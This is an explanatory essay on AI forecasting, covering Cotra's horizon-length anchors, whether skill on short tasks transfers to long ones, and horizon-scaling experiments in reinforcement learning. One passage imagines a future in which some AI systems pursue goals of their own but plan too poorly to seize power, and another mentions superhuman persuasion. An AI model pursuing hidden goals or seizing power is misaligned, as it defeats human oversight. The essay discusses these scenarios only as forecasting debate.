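# Evidence on whether language models' skill at short tasks extends to long ones

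## Two views of how language models come to handle long tasks

A language model is a neural network that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Companies have used these models to build systems that write software, search the web and operate a computer for hours at a time. These systems are more reliable on short tasks than on long ones, and forecasters disagree about what it would take to change that. Some expect a model that is good at short tasks to become good at long ones with little further training. Others think developers must train models separately on a great many long tasks, which is expensive because each practice attempt takes so long. The current form of this disagreement developed around a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released in September 2020.

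Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, a person or program scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. If an episode is scored only as a pass or fail, the model gets one piece of feedback for what may be many thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

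### Cotra's forecast and the horizon multiplier

Cotra forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose widespread use would speed up economic growth tenfold, doubling the economy every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the forecast, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Several of them have changed since, and people still argue about the forecast's structure.

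Cotra's calculation starts from the human brain. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she said her central estimate was that a synapse does the equivalent of one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) each time it fires. Synapses fire about once a second, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. She then multiplied this by ten. Her reasoning was that human-designed devices tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones, but that a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (the processing that corresponds to one second of human thought).

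On Cotra's median assumptions, a model of that size has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. To find how much data it takes to set them all, she used a scaling law, an empirical regularity that links the size of a model to its appetite for data:

D = K × P^α

Here D is the number of data points, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. Many theoretical results suggest an α of 1. The measurements available in 2020 ranged from 0.37 to 1.39, and Cotra chose a median of 0.8, which means that doubling the number of parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%. She estimated that her median model would need roughly 10¹³ data points. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" measurements of 2022 pointed to an α of 1.

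Cotra gave Filan examples of how much time one data point can cover. For a language model, it can be a single word, with feedback on how well the model predicted it. For a program that plays StarCraft, it can be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. Somebody who works for an hour on a hard maths problem and then looks up the answer gets one data point for the hour. In natural selection, an animal's entire life provides one data point, which is whether the animal reproduced.

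Cotra called this duration the effective horizon length, here written H. She defined H as the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before anyone can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H therefore concerns information more than clock time. It is longer when rewards are sparse or noisy, when consequences take long to play out, or when some kinds of input are rare but important. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, quotes her definition at length.

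In reinforcement learning, designers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step between the action and the reward, so rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 steps. The effective horizon is approximately 1/(1 − γ) or the length of the episode, whichever is smaller. By this measure, Cotra told Filan, the Atari-playing programs of 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, and the Dota and StarCraft programs of 2020 had horizons of five to ten minutes.

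Multiplying the three quantities gives the cost of training:

10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 10¹³ data points × H seconds per data point = H × 10²⁹ FLOP

Cotra's distributions centre on a figure ten times higher, probably because she combined whole probability distributions, whereas this calculation multiplies medians. She split the possible values of H into three ranges and weighted each by her probability that training in that range is the working approach that takes the least compute.

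| Range | H in subjective seconds | H in everyday units | Training cost at H × 10²⁹ FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 10³ | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10²⁹ to 10³² | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 10³ to 10⁶ | 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³² to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁵ to 10³⁸ | 15% |

For comparison, OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. The smallest entry in the table is a million times that. Raising H from 1 to 10⁹ adds another nine orders of magnitude, and nobody knew how to measure H. Cotra told Filan that H was the second most important number in the forecast, after the computing power of the brain.

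The long range, in a sense her conservative default, assumed training on complete examples of a task such as running a scientific project, each about a subjective year long. She gave it less weight than the others because she thought researchers would probably find something better. The short range is more plausible if most of the training computation goes into predicting text and images, and the long range if the hard part is learning how to learn and this takes data points as long as an animal generation.

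Multiplying by H assumes that a long episode teaches the model about as much as a short example does, so that it needs 10¹³ data points whatever their length. Later experiments tested that assumption directly. The written definition of H also counts both length and noise, which affect training differently. Cotra asked Filan to imagine an image classifier that finds out only half the time whether its answer was right. It needs more pictures, but a computer can process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. Someone making coffee, however, has to walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait and pour before there is any result to judge, and clear feedback at the end does not shorten that sequence. The usual remedy is to give proxy rewards along the way. Cotra was willing to extrapolate the noise from existing training runs but not the length, because horizons in published research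 were visibly growing.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three ranges of H. She put another 10% on a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and 10% on having to repeat the computation of all animal brains over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that she held back another 10% in case all of her anchors fall far below the true requirement.

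Cotra gave the remaining 5% to the lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the median estimate to near 10²⁸ FLOP to allow for human designs being inferior to the brain, but this was still below every entry in the table.

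She told Filan that she gave it less weight for two reasons. First, in every case she knew of, machine-learning systems had needed more practice than people to learn a task. Some colleagues argued that a well-ordered curriculum would change that, but they had not convinced her. Second, she found the low price suspicious, because if a million dollars' worth of computation were enough, somebody would very likely have done it already.

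### Two rival claims

One view is that skill at short tasks extends to long tasks with little further training. On this view, a long task is largely a series of short ones, so a model that can already write a function, spot a mistake and draft a plan has most of the skills needed to write a large program. If so, developers can do nearly all of the training with feedback every second or so, and H stays low. Cotra granted in 2020 that breaking long tasks into pieces could help a lot.

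The AI Futures Project supports this view with an analogy to people. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook into a global company without first practising on other twenty-year projects. He combined smaller skills, such as programming and hiring, with general ones, such as planning and working out what to learn next. If models acquire those general skills, the length of a project should matter less and less. The group expects the step from one-second tasks to one-day tasks to require more new skills than the step from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks.

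On the long-training view, competence at long tasks requires much training on long episodes. *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) presents the case for this view too. Developers train mostly on short tasks because these are quick to run and easy to grade. They can easily arrange a billion next-token predictions, but a billion video games of ten hours each would take more than a million years to play, and there are not a billion video games. On this view, people can manage long tasks without so much training because they learn from few examples and because hundreds of millions of years of evolution selected for long pursuits, such as finding mates and avoiding predators. The essay also cites a public experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon and spent hours in levels that a person finishes in minutes, going in circles and repeating what it had already done.

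A model getting lost in a video game is weaker evidence for the long-training view than it seems. The failure supports that view only if it comes from having had no practice with long games, and it could also come from misreading the screen or keeping poor notes.

Cotra suggested that learning itself might be a skill that requires long training episodes. The direct way to train a model to master unfamiliar, difficult subjects from scratch is to have it learn many of them, and each subject is then one data point that lasts as long as the learning takes. Researchers call this meta-learning. It was the main reason her median estimate of H was as high as several subjective hours.

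The two views differ on whether long tasks require an ability that short ones never exercise. Remembering on Thursday why one rejected a design on Monday might be such an ability. Or it might be ordinary reasoning applied to good notes, which a model could learn from short examples and the vast written record of other people's long projects. One can also hold a position in between, as the AI Futures Project does. It attributes models' present weakness on long tasks to a lack of practice, but expects models to need less practice as their general skills accumulate.

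The lifetime anchor combines two claims. The first is that a model can learn with brain-like sample efficiency. A human childhood and youth supply about 10⁹ seconds of experience, or thirty-two years, while the short-horizon path uses 10¹³ seconds, or roughly 320,000 years, even at H = 1. A model on the lifetime anchor would therefore have to learn from ten thousand times less experience. The second claim is that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training. Thirty-two years have room for only about thirty year-long projects, far too few to learn from by repetition alone. The short-horizon path also requires this transfer, but not the sample efficiency.

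Evidence of transfer therefore supports both the lifetime anchor and short-horizon training. A forum commenter proposed in 2022 that transfer requiring unexpectedly little training would favour the lifetime anchor. That was correct, but it would favour short-horizon training about as much. It would make the long-training view less probable and leave the odds between the other two hypotheses roughly unchanged. Evidence for the lifetime anchor in particular would have to concern efficiency. Cotra's example is good performance on language tasks from a model that has read only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime.

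### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for at least four quantities. Cotra's effective horizon length is the delay during training before useful feedback arrives. Step count is the number of dependent steps or actions that a task requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long-running AI agents, uses "horizon" in this sense and treats it as a property of the task itself. Time horizon is a property of a model. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made this measure popular. Some authors instead count the tokens, or units of text, that a run consumes or produces.

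In practice, a run can be long by one measure and short by another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code and then start a server. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens, though the decisions stay easy. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. Measuring length from transcripts therefore counts some of the model's mistakes as task difficulty.

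All four quantities also differ from long context and long-term memory, which Chen and colleagues carefully distinguish from each other. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, including the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and stores its notes. A model with a short context can complete a long task if the harness summarises the work as it goes. A system with a very large context may keep nothing from earlier sessions, and one that remembers a user's preferences for years may never face a task of more than three steps. A larger context window is therefore weak evidence that skill at short tasks has extended to long ones.

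Confusing these meanings can make a result seem to support the opposite conclusion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early-2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's forecast, concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because METR's measurements show models already completing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that models complete, while Cotra's seconds are the delay before feedback in training. The AI Futures Project briefly notes that the two definitions differ. If a model trained almost entirely on second-by-second feedback could complete tasks of several hours, that would be some evidence for short-horizon training. To rule out the short range, someone would have to train a model with the compute it calls for, 10²⁹ FLOP or more with 2020 algorithms, and find that the model still wasn't transformative.

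### The 2022 revision and the forecast's record

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she now thought short-horizon training was more likely to suffice. She added a scenario in which developers do little more than scale up language models to roughly the size of a brain. It used an H of about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 in her original short-horizon range. In the version she found most likely, reinforcement learning would follow pretraining but use many orders of magnitude less data.

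Cotra said she had seen little sign in two years that meta-learning over long tasks took less training than she had supposed. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in their instructions, but she discounted this because a person would see such a pattern in moments. Nor was she impressed on this point by EfficientZero, a game-playing system, because it took a couple of hours per game to learn facts that she guessed a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

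Cotra had lowered her standard for what a model must do to transform the world. She had come to think that it need not automate all of science, because automating most of AI research would speed up everything else. Programming suits short-horizon training unusually well, because there is a great deal of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. Her revision therefore rests on the possibility that the first transformative systems can do without some of the long-horizon skills, and it is little evidence that those skills are easy to train.

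Cotra's median of around 2050 now looks late. Astral Codex Ten traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and later data put at about 200%. With smaller errors on hardware and spending, this meant that effective computation (the computation available for a training run, adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold implied by the forecast. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model gave a median of 2043, which moves to 2030 when the measured rates are used.

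This correction does not change H. Growth that fast also reduces the difference H makes in calendar time. The nine orders of magnitude between one second and 32 years amount to about 16 years of progress at the rate Cotra expected and a little under nine at the observed rate, if those rates can be sustained. Astral Codex Ten adds that her dates would barely have changed if she had kept only a horizon of hours to days and discarded every other anchor.

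## Why better performance on short tasks does not decide between them

A 2022 forum discussion of Cotra's forecast contains an argument that most improvements on short tests give almost no reason to favor either the cheap-transfer view or the long-training view. Developers release models with better scores on these tests several times a year, and each time some people conclude that systems able to handle long projects must be close. One participant in the discussion proposed an observation that would distinguish the two views, but admitted that nobody knew how much of it to expect.

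### Shah's complaint

The discussion began with a short post by Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the intellectual range of a person.) People kept telling Shah that some new result should make him expect powerful AI sooner. In what he called an unfair rant, he replied that they couldn't know which way he should revise his forecast, because they didn't know what he had expected. If he had expected the result, he had already taken it into account.

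His complaint rests on a theorem of probability known as conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis T and a possible observation E:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E)

P(T | E) is the probability of T once E has happened. A person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So anyone who is sure that next year's news will make them more confident should already be more confident today.

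A result that a forecaster already expects can raise her forecast only slightly. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she originally forecast about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose she had been 90% sure that some model would soon pass a certain exam. If a pass would have raised her forecast to 16%, a fail would have had to lower it to 6%, since the weighted average of the two (0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6%) must equal her original 15%. Even if a fail would have lowered it to zero, a pass could not have raised it above 16.7%.

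The theorem allows beliefs to move a great deal, as long as nobody can foresee the average direction. One forecaster gave an 80% chance that, at some point in the next three years, the median on a public question about general AI would move at least five years earlier, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened. The median moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later to March 2038.

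Shah could remember only two big changes in his forecast. One was adopting Cotra's dates, mainly because her reasoning matched his and she had done the calculations. The other came from OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. Shah had expected such a game to require advances in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of a system sets subgoals and another learns to reach them. OpenAI instead used PPO, a standard algorithm, with extra rewards for intermediate achievements and random variation in the game's conditions. Shah immediately started looking for a new account of how AI progress works, but took more than a year to find one he liked.

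OpenAI Five's performance on a long task surprised Shah, but it is poor evidence that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training. The system practised on an enormous amount of Dota, and extra rewards gave it feedback sooner. Shah learned that long practice could work without a special algorithm, but not whether a system could do without the practice.

People can also easily believe, after seeing a result, that they expected it all along. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern mocks how people came to treat the gains from making models larger as boringly obvious. Shah's defence is sound for someone who really did expect the result, but an outsider can check that only if the expectation was recorded beforehand.

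He suspected that his questioners had confused two questions. They wanted to know why their dates were earlier than his. It would have been useful to ask why a given result doesn't imply short timelines, but they asked why he hadn't changed his mind when it came out, and the answer to that depends on what he had expected beforehand.

### The likelihood ratio

To choose between two views, one needs to know how strongly each led people to expect the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. It multiplies the odds:

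new odds = old odds × P(E | cheap transfer) / P(E | long training)

In this example with invented figures, someone starts at even odds between two views. The first is that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training, and the second is that long tasks require training on long tasks. A model then sets a record on a test of short questions. That result had a probability of 0.9 under both views, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, however impressive the record is. Next, a model trained only on short problems solves much longer ones. That result had a probability of 0.6 under the first view and 0.2 under the second, so the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability of the first view rises from 50% to 75%.

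If the model had failed on the longer problems, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the probability of the cheap-transfer view would have fallen to 33%. Before the test, this person should have put the chance of success at 40%, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. The probabilities after success and failure, weighted by the chance of each, then average to the original 50%, as they must, because 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%.

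In practice, few results have a ratio of exactly 1. Suppose that each of twenty record test scores had a probability of 0.95 on one view and 0.90 on the other. Each would multiply the odds by only 1.06, but all twenty together would multiply them by almost 3 if they were independent. They are far from independent, because the same larger models and better training methods produce most of them. The records after the first few therefore add little evidence.

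### What either view would lead one to expect

Another participant replied to Shah that one could keep Cotra's framework but change the weights on its parts. This participant had stopped discounting the lifetime anchor, Cotra's hypothesis based on the computation in a human upbringing. Cotra had doubted it because machine learning has poor sample efficiency and because the price seemed suspiciously low. PaLM, a large Google language model released in 2022, seemed capable enough to weaken both reasons. Perhaps a different training method could already get far more out of the same data and computation, so that only an algorithm was missing. But the participant agreed with Shah that Gato, a DeepMind network that played video games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm, was no reason to change one's predicted dates.

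A third person's comment compares the lifetime anchor with Cotra's original weights, but its section on long tasks compares transfer that takes little compute with long training.

On either view, models should steadily improve at short language tasks. The long-training view holds that models soon become excellent at short tasks that people can specify in words, and that long-term planning arrives later because it doesn't develop automatically alongside those skills. The commenter thought that people with very short timelines often picture only one alternative, in which progress stalls, the scaling laws bend, and models stay mediocre even at short tasks, but hardly anyone on the other side of this debate believed that.

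The commenter held that several kinds of result do not decide between the views. Models might learn many short tasks without much transfer between them. Users might get a model to do a particular short task by choosing their instructions well. Or models might improve across a widening range of tasks that don't take people long. Much of the excitement in 2022 was about results like these.

AI would still be impressive if the long-training view were true. In the commenter's sketch of such a world ten years on, AI has taken over many jobs, can manage certain kinds of short-term persuasion, and speeds up research without replacing the researchers. Some systems pursue goals of their own, but people can detect this, and the systems are too poor at long-term planning to seize power. Someone living in this world would see astonishing demonstrations every few months and might well conclude that the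 cheap-transfer view was correct.

Some people argue that long-horizon skill hardly matters, because a system with superhuman persuasion over short conversations might do terrible harm, or might give reckless people so much influence that later safety efforts come too late. The commenter called this changing the subject. It may be a good argument for worrying about narrow systems, but anyone making it would have to explain separately how the disaster happens, and it is not evidence that skill at short tasks extends to long ones.

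Better performance on short tasks has a ratio near 1, so it hardly changes the odds between the two views, but it does make later tests of transfer more informative. If a model can't reliably add two numbers, its failure to complete a page of accounts is expected on both views. If it adds almost perfectly and still can't complete the page, the failure is more probable on the long-training view.

### The proposed observation and its missing baseline

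The commenter then asked what evidence would favour the lifetime anchor. AGI within five years obviously would. Short of that, the commenter proposed looking for unexpectedly easy generalisation from shorter tasks to longer ones, for instance from single reasoning steps to many, without much fine-tuning.

This is the right kind of observation, because the two views disagree about how easily skill at short tasks transfers to long ones. It could serve as the observation in the worked example that has probability 0.6 under one view and 0.2 under the other, but nobody had derived those probabilities from anything.

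Both views allow for some transfer from short tasks to long ones. Cotra's default forecast assumes that models will generalise from shorter tasks to longer ones to some degree, and that they will need fewer and fewer examples to pick up a new task. It needs these assumptions because it predicts that these abilities will reach a transformative level within a few decades. So if a critic points to a model that handles somewhat longer problems than it trained on, that result is consistent with the forecast. The commenter concluded that one would have to look for "more of it than we expected to see", and that this was very hard to judge.

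Experimental results are hard to interpret because Cotra's numbers describe only a transformative model. Nobody can work out from them how well a model a thousand times cheaper should do on ten-step problems after training on three-step ones. Two people can therefore see the same result and honestly disagree about whether it was better than expected.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage from the book *Superforecasting* about predictions that give no date. These predictions seem perfectly clear when they are made because everyone has roughly the same period in mind, but memories fade and the parties end up arguing about what the prediction meant. "Unexpectedly cheap" has a similar defect because it doesn't specify an amount.

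In a separate exchange, two people discussed whether the forecast could be used to make a prediction about weaker systems by replacing the human brain with that of a bee or a raven. One of them assumed medium-horizon training, ten times as many parameters as the animal has synapses, and one data point per parameter. The forecast might then give a date of around 2030 for AI as impressive as the animal, which would be too late if such AI already existed. This person was not convinced that it did, though they considered the quality of machine vision a good argument that it did, and they asked to see the calculation done properly.

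Even a careful version of that calculation would not give the commenter what they needed. It would estimate when a system reaches a general level of ability, but not how it gets there. A system can reach the level of a bee through transfer that takes little extra training or through a huge amount of practice. A useful baseline has to state how much success on longer tasks to expect from a given amount of training on shorter ones. Researchers can set one by writing down predictions before an experiment, or by calculating how well a model should do on longer tasks based on its short-task accuracy alone.

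### The argument from evolution

The commenter did think there was already some indirect evidence for Cotra's original weights. If animals that are good at short tasks could easily become good at long-term planning, bees and mice would probably have evolved into intelligent long-term planners. The commenter also argued that human engineers are not usually vastly better than evolution at designing things, so building AGI with only as much compute as the lifetime anchor assumes would be a glaring exception.

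The commenter liked this argument because it concerns something that happened, whereas no one had yet observed the expected leap from short tasks to long ones. The commenter also conceded that evolution and engineers work under different constraints, and that people might do better in this case.

A summer worker bee lives for about six weeks, so she would gain little from being able to plan a year ahead, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Given those constraints, bees would quite probably not plan that far ahead even if planning is easy to learn, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than the argument suggests. The view that skill transfers easily from short tasks to long ones also doesn't require that a brain the size of a bee's could do it. Its supporters expect transfer in models that already have a broad range of skills.

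Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out another difference. In most species, whatever an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and only changes in the genome reach the next generation. If a mouse learned to plan over months, its young would have to start again from nothing. Developers can keep a trained network, copy it and continue its training, so they might have good reason to train a skill that was never worth the effort for a mouse to learn. This weakens the inference from animals to machines, though it doesn't show that the skill is easy to acquire.

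Another participant replied that neural networks might turn computation into ability more efficiently than brains do. Developers train networks by gradient descent, an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, which may be a better version of the best learning method that living tissue can implement. Language models are also trained on far more varied material than any person encounters, so they may get more new material per unit of computation and therefore generalise better.

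The reply rebuts the claim that nothing can beat biology, but it offers little support for the view that skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little extra training. The comparison of learning algorithms is a conjecture. The variety of internet text might well help a model generalise, but covering many subjects is different from practising staying on one task for a month. Models at the time also needed far more text than a person ever reads, which makes it harder to argue that they learn more efficiently.

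People sometimes answer the argument from evolution by saying that humans learn to plan over decades from one ordinary upbringing. In one exchange, someone objected that this shows what an infant's brain can do with a lifetime of experience, and that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can't use the same experience nearly as well. The human case shows that such learning is possible, but leaves open how much training a transformer needs before it can learn that way.

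### Learning from a few examples, and from bees

The participant who had become more favorable to the lifetime anchor cited the spread of few-shot learning as a reason. A few-shot learner can learn a task from a handful of examples, while older systems needed thousands. If sample inefficiency was the main argument against the lifetime anchor, each improvement in few-shot learning should weaken it.

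A participant in the discussion pointed out in reply that animals with small brains, such as bees, are few-shot learners too. The Conversation's *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution* describes bees that quickly learn to tell types of art apart, recognise abstract concepts and navigate to particular places. Yet bees can't do anything like a year-long project. Few-shot learning can evidently exist without skill at long tasks, so seeing it in a language model gives little reason to expect that skill to follow.

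That shows few-shot learning isn't proof, but it doesn't reduce the likelihood ratio to 1, because an ability can occur without long-term planning and still be more common alongside it. Few-shot learning also remains relevant to the lifetime anchor's requirement for sample efficiency, whatever the length of the tasks. The bee reply is stronger on the question of long tasks, since recognising a pattern from five examples has little in common, on the surface, with keeping a project on course for five months.

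Research on bees has since complicated the other side of the argument too. Raihani's *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* discusses a 2026 paper in which bumblebees solved a problem they had never met before, an ability researchers generally attribute only to parrots, primates and people. The bees learned to move an object underneath a reward and climb on it. Many managed this even when they couldn't see the reward, which suggests that they were pursuing a goal they remembered.

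The argument from evolution assumes that bees cannot plan. If a bee can remember a goal and arrange things to reach it, then a tiny brain is capable of at least rudimentary planning, and evolution made slightly more use of the opportunity than the commenter supposed. The result weakens the argument but does not refute it, because a task that takes a bee a short while is still very far from human-scale planning.

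### Chains of thought

One participant offered what they considered weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, and for the view that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers, appeared to grow as models got larger. This is at least the right type of observation if scale improves multi-step reasoning without extra training on multi-step problems, but it also had no agreed baseline.

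Some supporters of the lifetime anchor went much further, arguing that once a model matches people on a wide-ranging comprehension test, it will be able to sustain a train of thought, hold things in working memory and plan over very long periods as people do. The commenter who had set out the main argument replied that this relied at best on evidence nobody had yet observed. Models were improving at more and more short tasks, which fits either view, but nobody had seen that improvement extend to long ones.

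In another reply in the discussion, a commenter accepted the leap for the sake of argument but questioned what would follow from it. They argued that a system that can keep a train of thought running would not necessarily be comparable to a person, let alone able to take over the world. They supposed that the hope was amplification, in which many steps of modest reasoning add up to something better than any single step. But they would be surprised if this led to novel, high-quality scientific papers with the models available then or five years later, even in fields that need no experiments.

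The prediction about papers covers the period up to about 2027, and the logical point would hold even if it failed. A long project requires continuing to reason and noticing when an early assumption was wrong. A fluent chain of ten thousand steps can carry a mistake from the second step to the last. A test of whether skill at short tasks transfers easily to long ones therefore has to check whether the longer task was done correctly, since the length of the reasoning shows only that the model kept going.

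## How training cost grows with the length of the task

Cotra's forecast assumes that the compute needed for training rises in proportion to the effective horizon length. Researchers have since measured how much more training a network needs when feedback is harder to interpret or a task takes more steps. Most of their results concern the resources needed to train on long tasks, and only some help to show whether developers have to train on them.

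Researchers who think skill at short tasks transfers to long ones and those who think long tasks need their own training can agree that training directly on long episodes is expensive, but they expect different results from a model trained only on short versions of a task. The first group expects the model to manage the longer versions too, and to gain little from added long episodes. The second expects it to do badly on the longer versions and to keep improving as developers give it more and longer episodes.

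### The MNIST experiment

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) comes closest to measuring Cotra's quantity. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each timestep, a small network classifies a random digit and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next digit is random whatever the answer, so no answer has later consequences.

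The task therefore has a natural horizon of one step. Hilton and colleagues lengthened it artificially by changing γ, the discount factor on later rewards. They defined the horizon h by

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

With h = 1, γ is 0 and the algorithm credits each answer only with its own reward. With h = 256, the longest horizon tested, γ is about 0.992, and the algorithm also credits each answer with rewards for the next few hundred digits, which the answer did not affect. The digits and rewards are the same at every horizon, so only the difficulty of working out which answer produced which reward changes.

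The unearned rewards act as noise. The algorithm improves the network by estimating, from a sample of answers, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. This estimate is called the policy gradient, and it varies from sample to sample. For a simple version of the algorithm, the variance is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the variation inherent in the task, and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. (Strictly, both are matrices.) Neither depends on h.

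The expression in brackets follows from the way discounting works. A reward that arrives k steps later counts with weight γᵏ. The variances of independent terms add up in proportion to their squared weights, so the noise is proportional to

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4

and Π absorbs the factor of a quarter. At h = 1 the noise vanishes. At large h the bracket is almost equal to h, so the total variance rises along a straight line that starts above zero.

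An algorithm can cancel out c times as much variance by averaging over c times as many samples. The number of interactions needed to reach a given level of performance should therefore also follow a straight line:

interactions = a + b × h

Here a is the amount of training needed to learn the task itself, and b is the extra training needed for each additional step of horizon. Both depend on the size of the network and how well it has to perform.

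To test this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes for about 34 million interactions each and counted how many interactions each network needed to reach a 1% failure rate. The counts grew almost linearly with the horizon, h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons the count fell as h rose, which they suspected was due to poorly tuned training settings.

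Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 1,000,000 and b is 10,000.

| Horizon h | Interactions under a + b × h | Interactions if cost were strictly proportional to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 101,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 101,000,000 | 10,100,000,000 |

Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only about doubles the number of interactions needed for training, because the network needs at least a million interactions however short the horizon is. Lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number by about 50. After that, doubling the horizon almost doubles the number.

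Long horizons require less training than strict proportionality implies, because part of the training needed is fixed. With these figures, the reduction cannot exceed a factor of (a + b)/b, or 101, however long the horizon. Cotra's horizons span nine orders of magnitude, and a reduction of that size would remove two of them.

### What the experiment implies for the forecast

Hilton and colleagues concluded that their result supports and refines Cotra's analysis. Her effective horizon length combines the delay before feedback with noise and the sparsity of rewards, whereas they studied the length of the horizon alone. For a given task, training cost eventually becomes proportional to the horizon, but only once the part that doesn't depend on the horizon is negligible. They did not know whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.

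They also studied how the horizon penalty changes with model size. Suppose training a model with N parameters efficiently takes c × Nᵏ units of computation. In the MNIST experiment, a longer horizon mostly raised c and left k about the same. This matters because Cotra had to extrapolate from small networks to one the size of a brain. If longer horizons also raised k, the penalty would be far larger for a brain-sized model than for any network in the experiment. The fitted curves gave weak evidence of a higher k for longer horizons, but the larger networks had not trained long enough to confirm this or rule it out.

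Other tasks in the same paper differed greatly in c. To use computation efficiently, a network needs about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as a network of the same size needs on MNIST with h = 1. Horizon length plausibly explains part of that gap, but Dota 2 differs from reading digits in many other ways, and no one has worked out how much of the gap comes from length.

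The Dota 2 results also bear on the sample efficiency that the lifetime anchor requires. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to learn as much as an extremely large network would from five billion interactions, which would make people 100 to 1,000 times more sample-efficient. The networks started with no knowledge, however, so the gap should be smaller for pretrained models.

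Hilton and colleagues trained separate networks from scratch at each horizon, so none of these measurements tests whether skill at short tasks transfers to long ones. The straight line is about equally likely whether that skill transfers with little extra training or models must be trained on long tasks. The line helps estimate how much training would be needed in the second case.

### When success is hard to find

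The MNIST network gets a reward for every correct answer, and even random guesses are right about a tenth of the time, so it has rewards to learn from at the start of training. In a long task graded only as a pass or fail at the end, a model may work for hours and learn nothing, because it has never succeeded.

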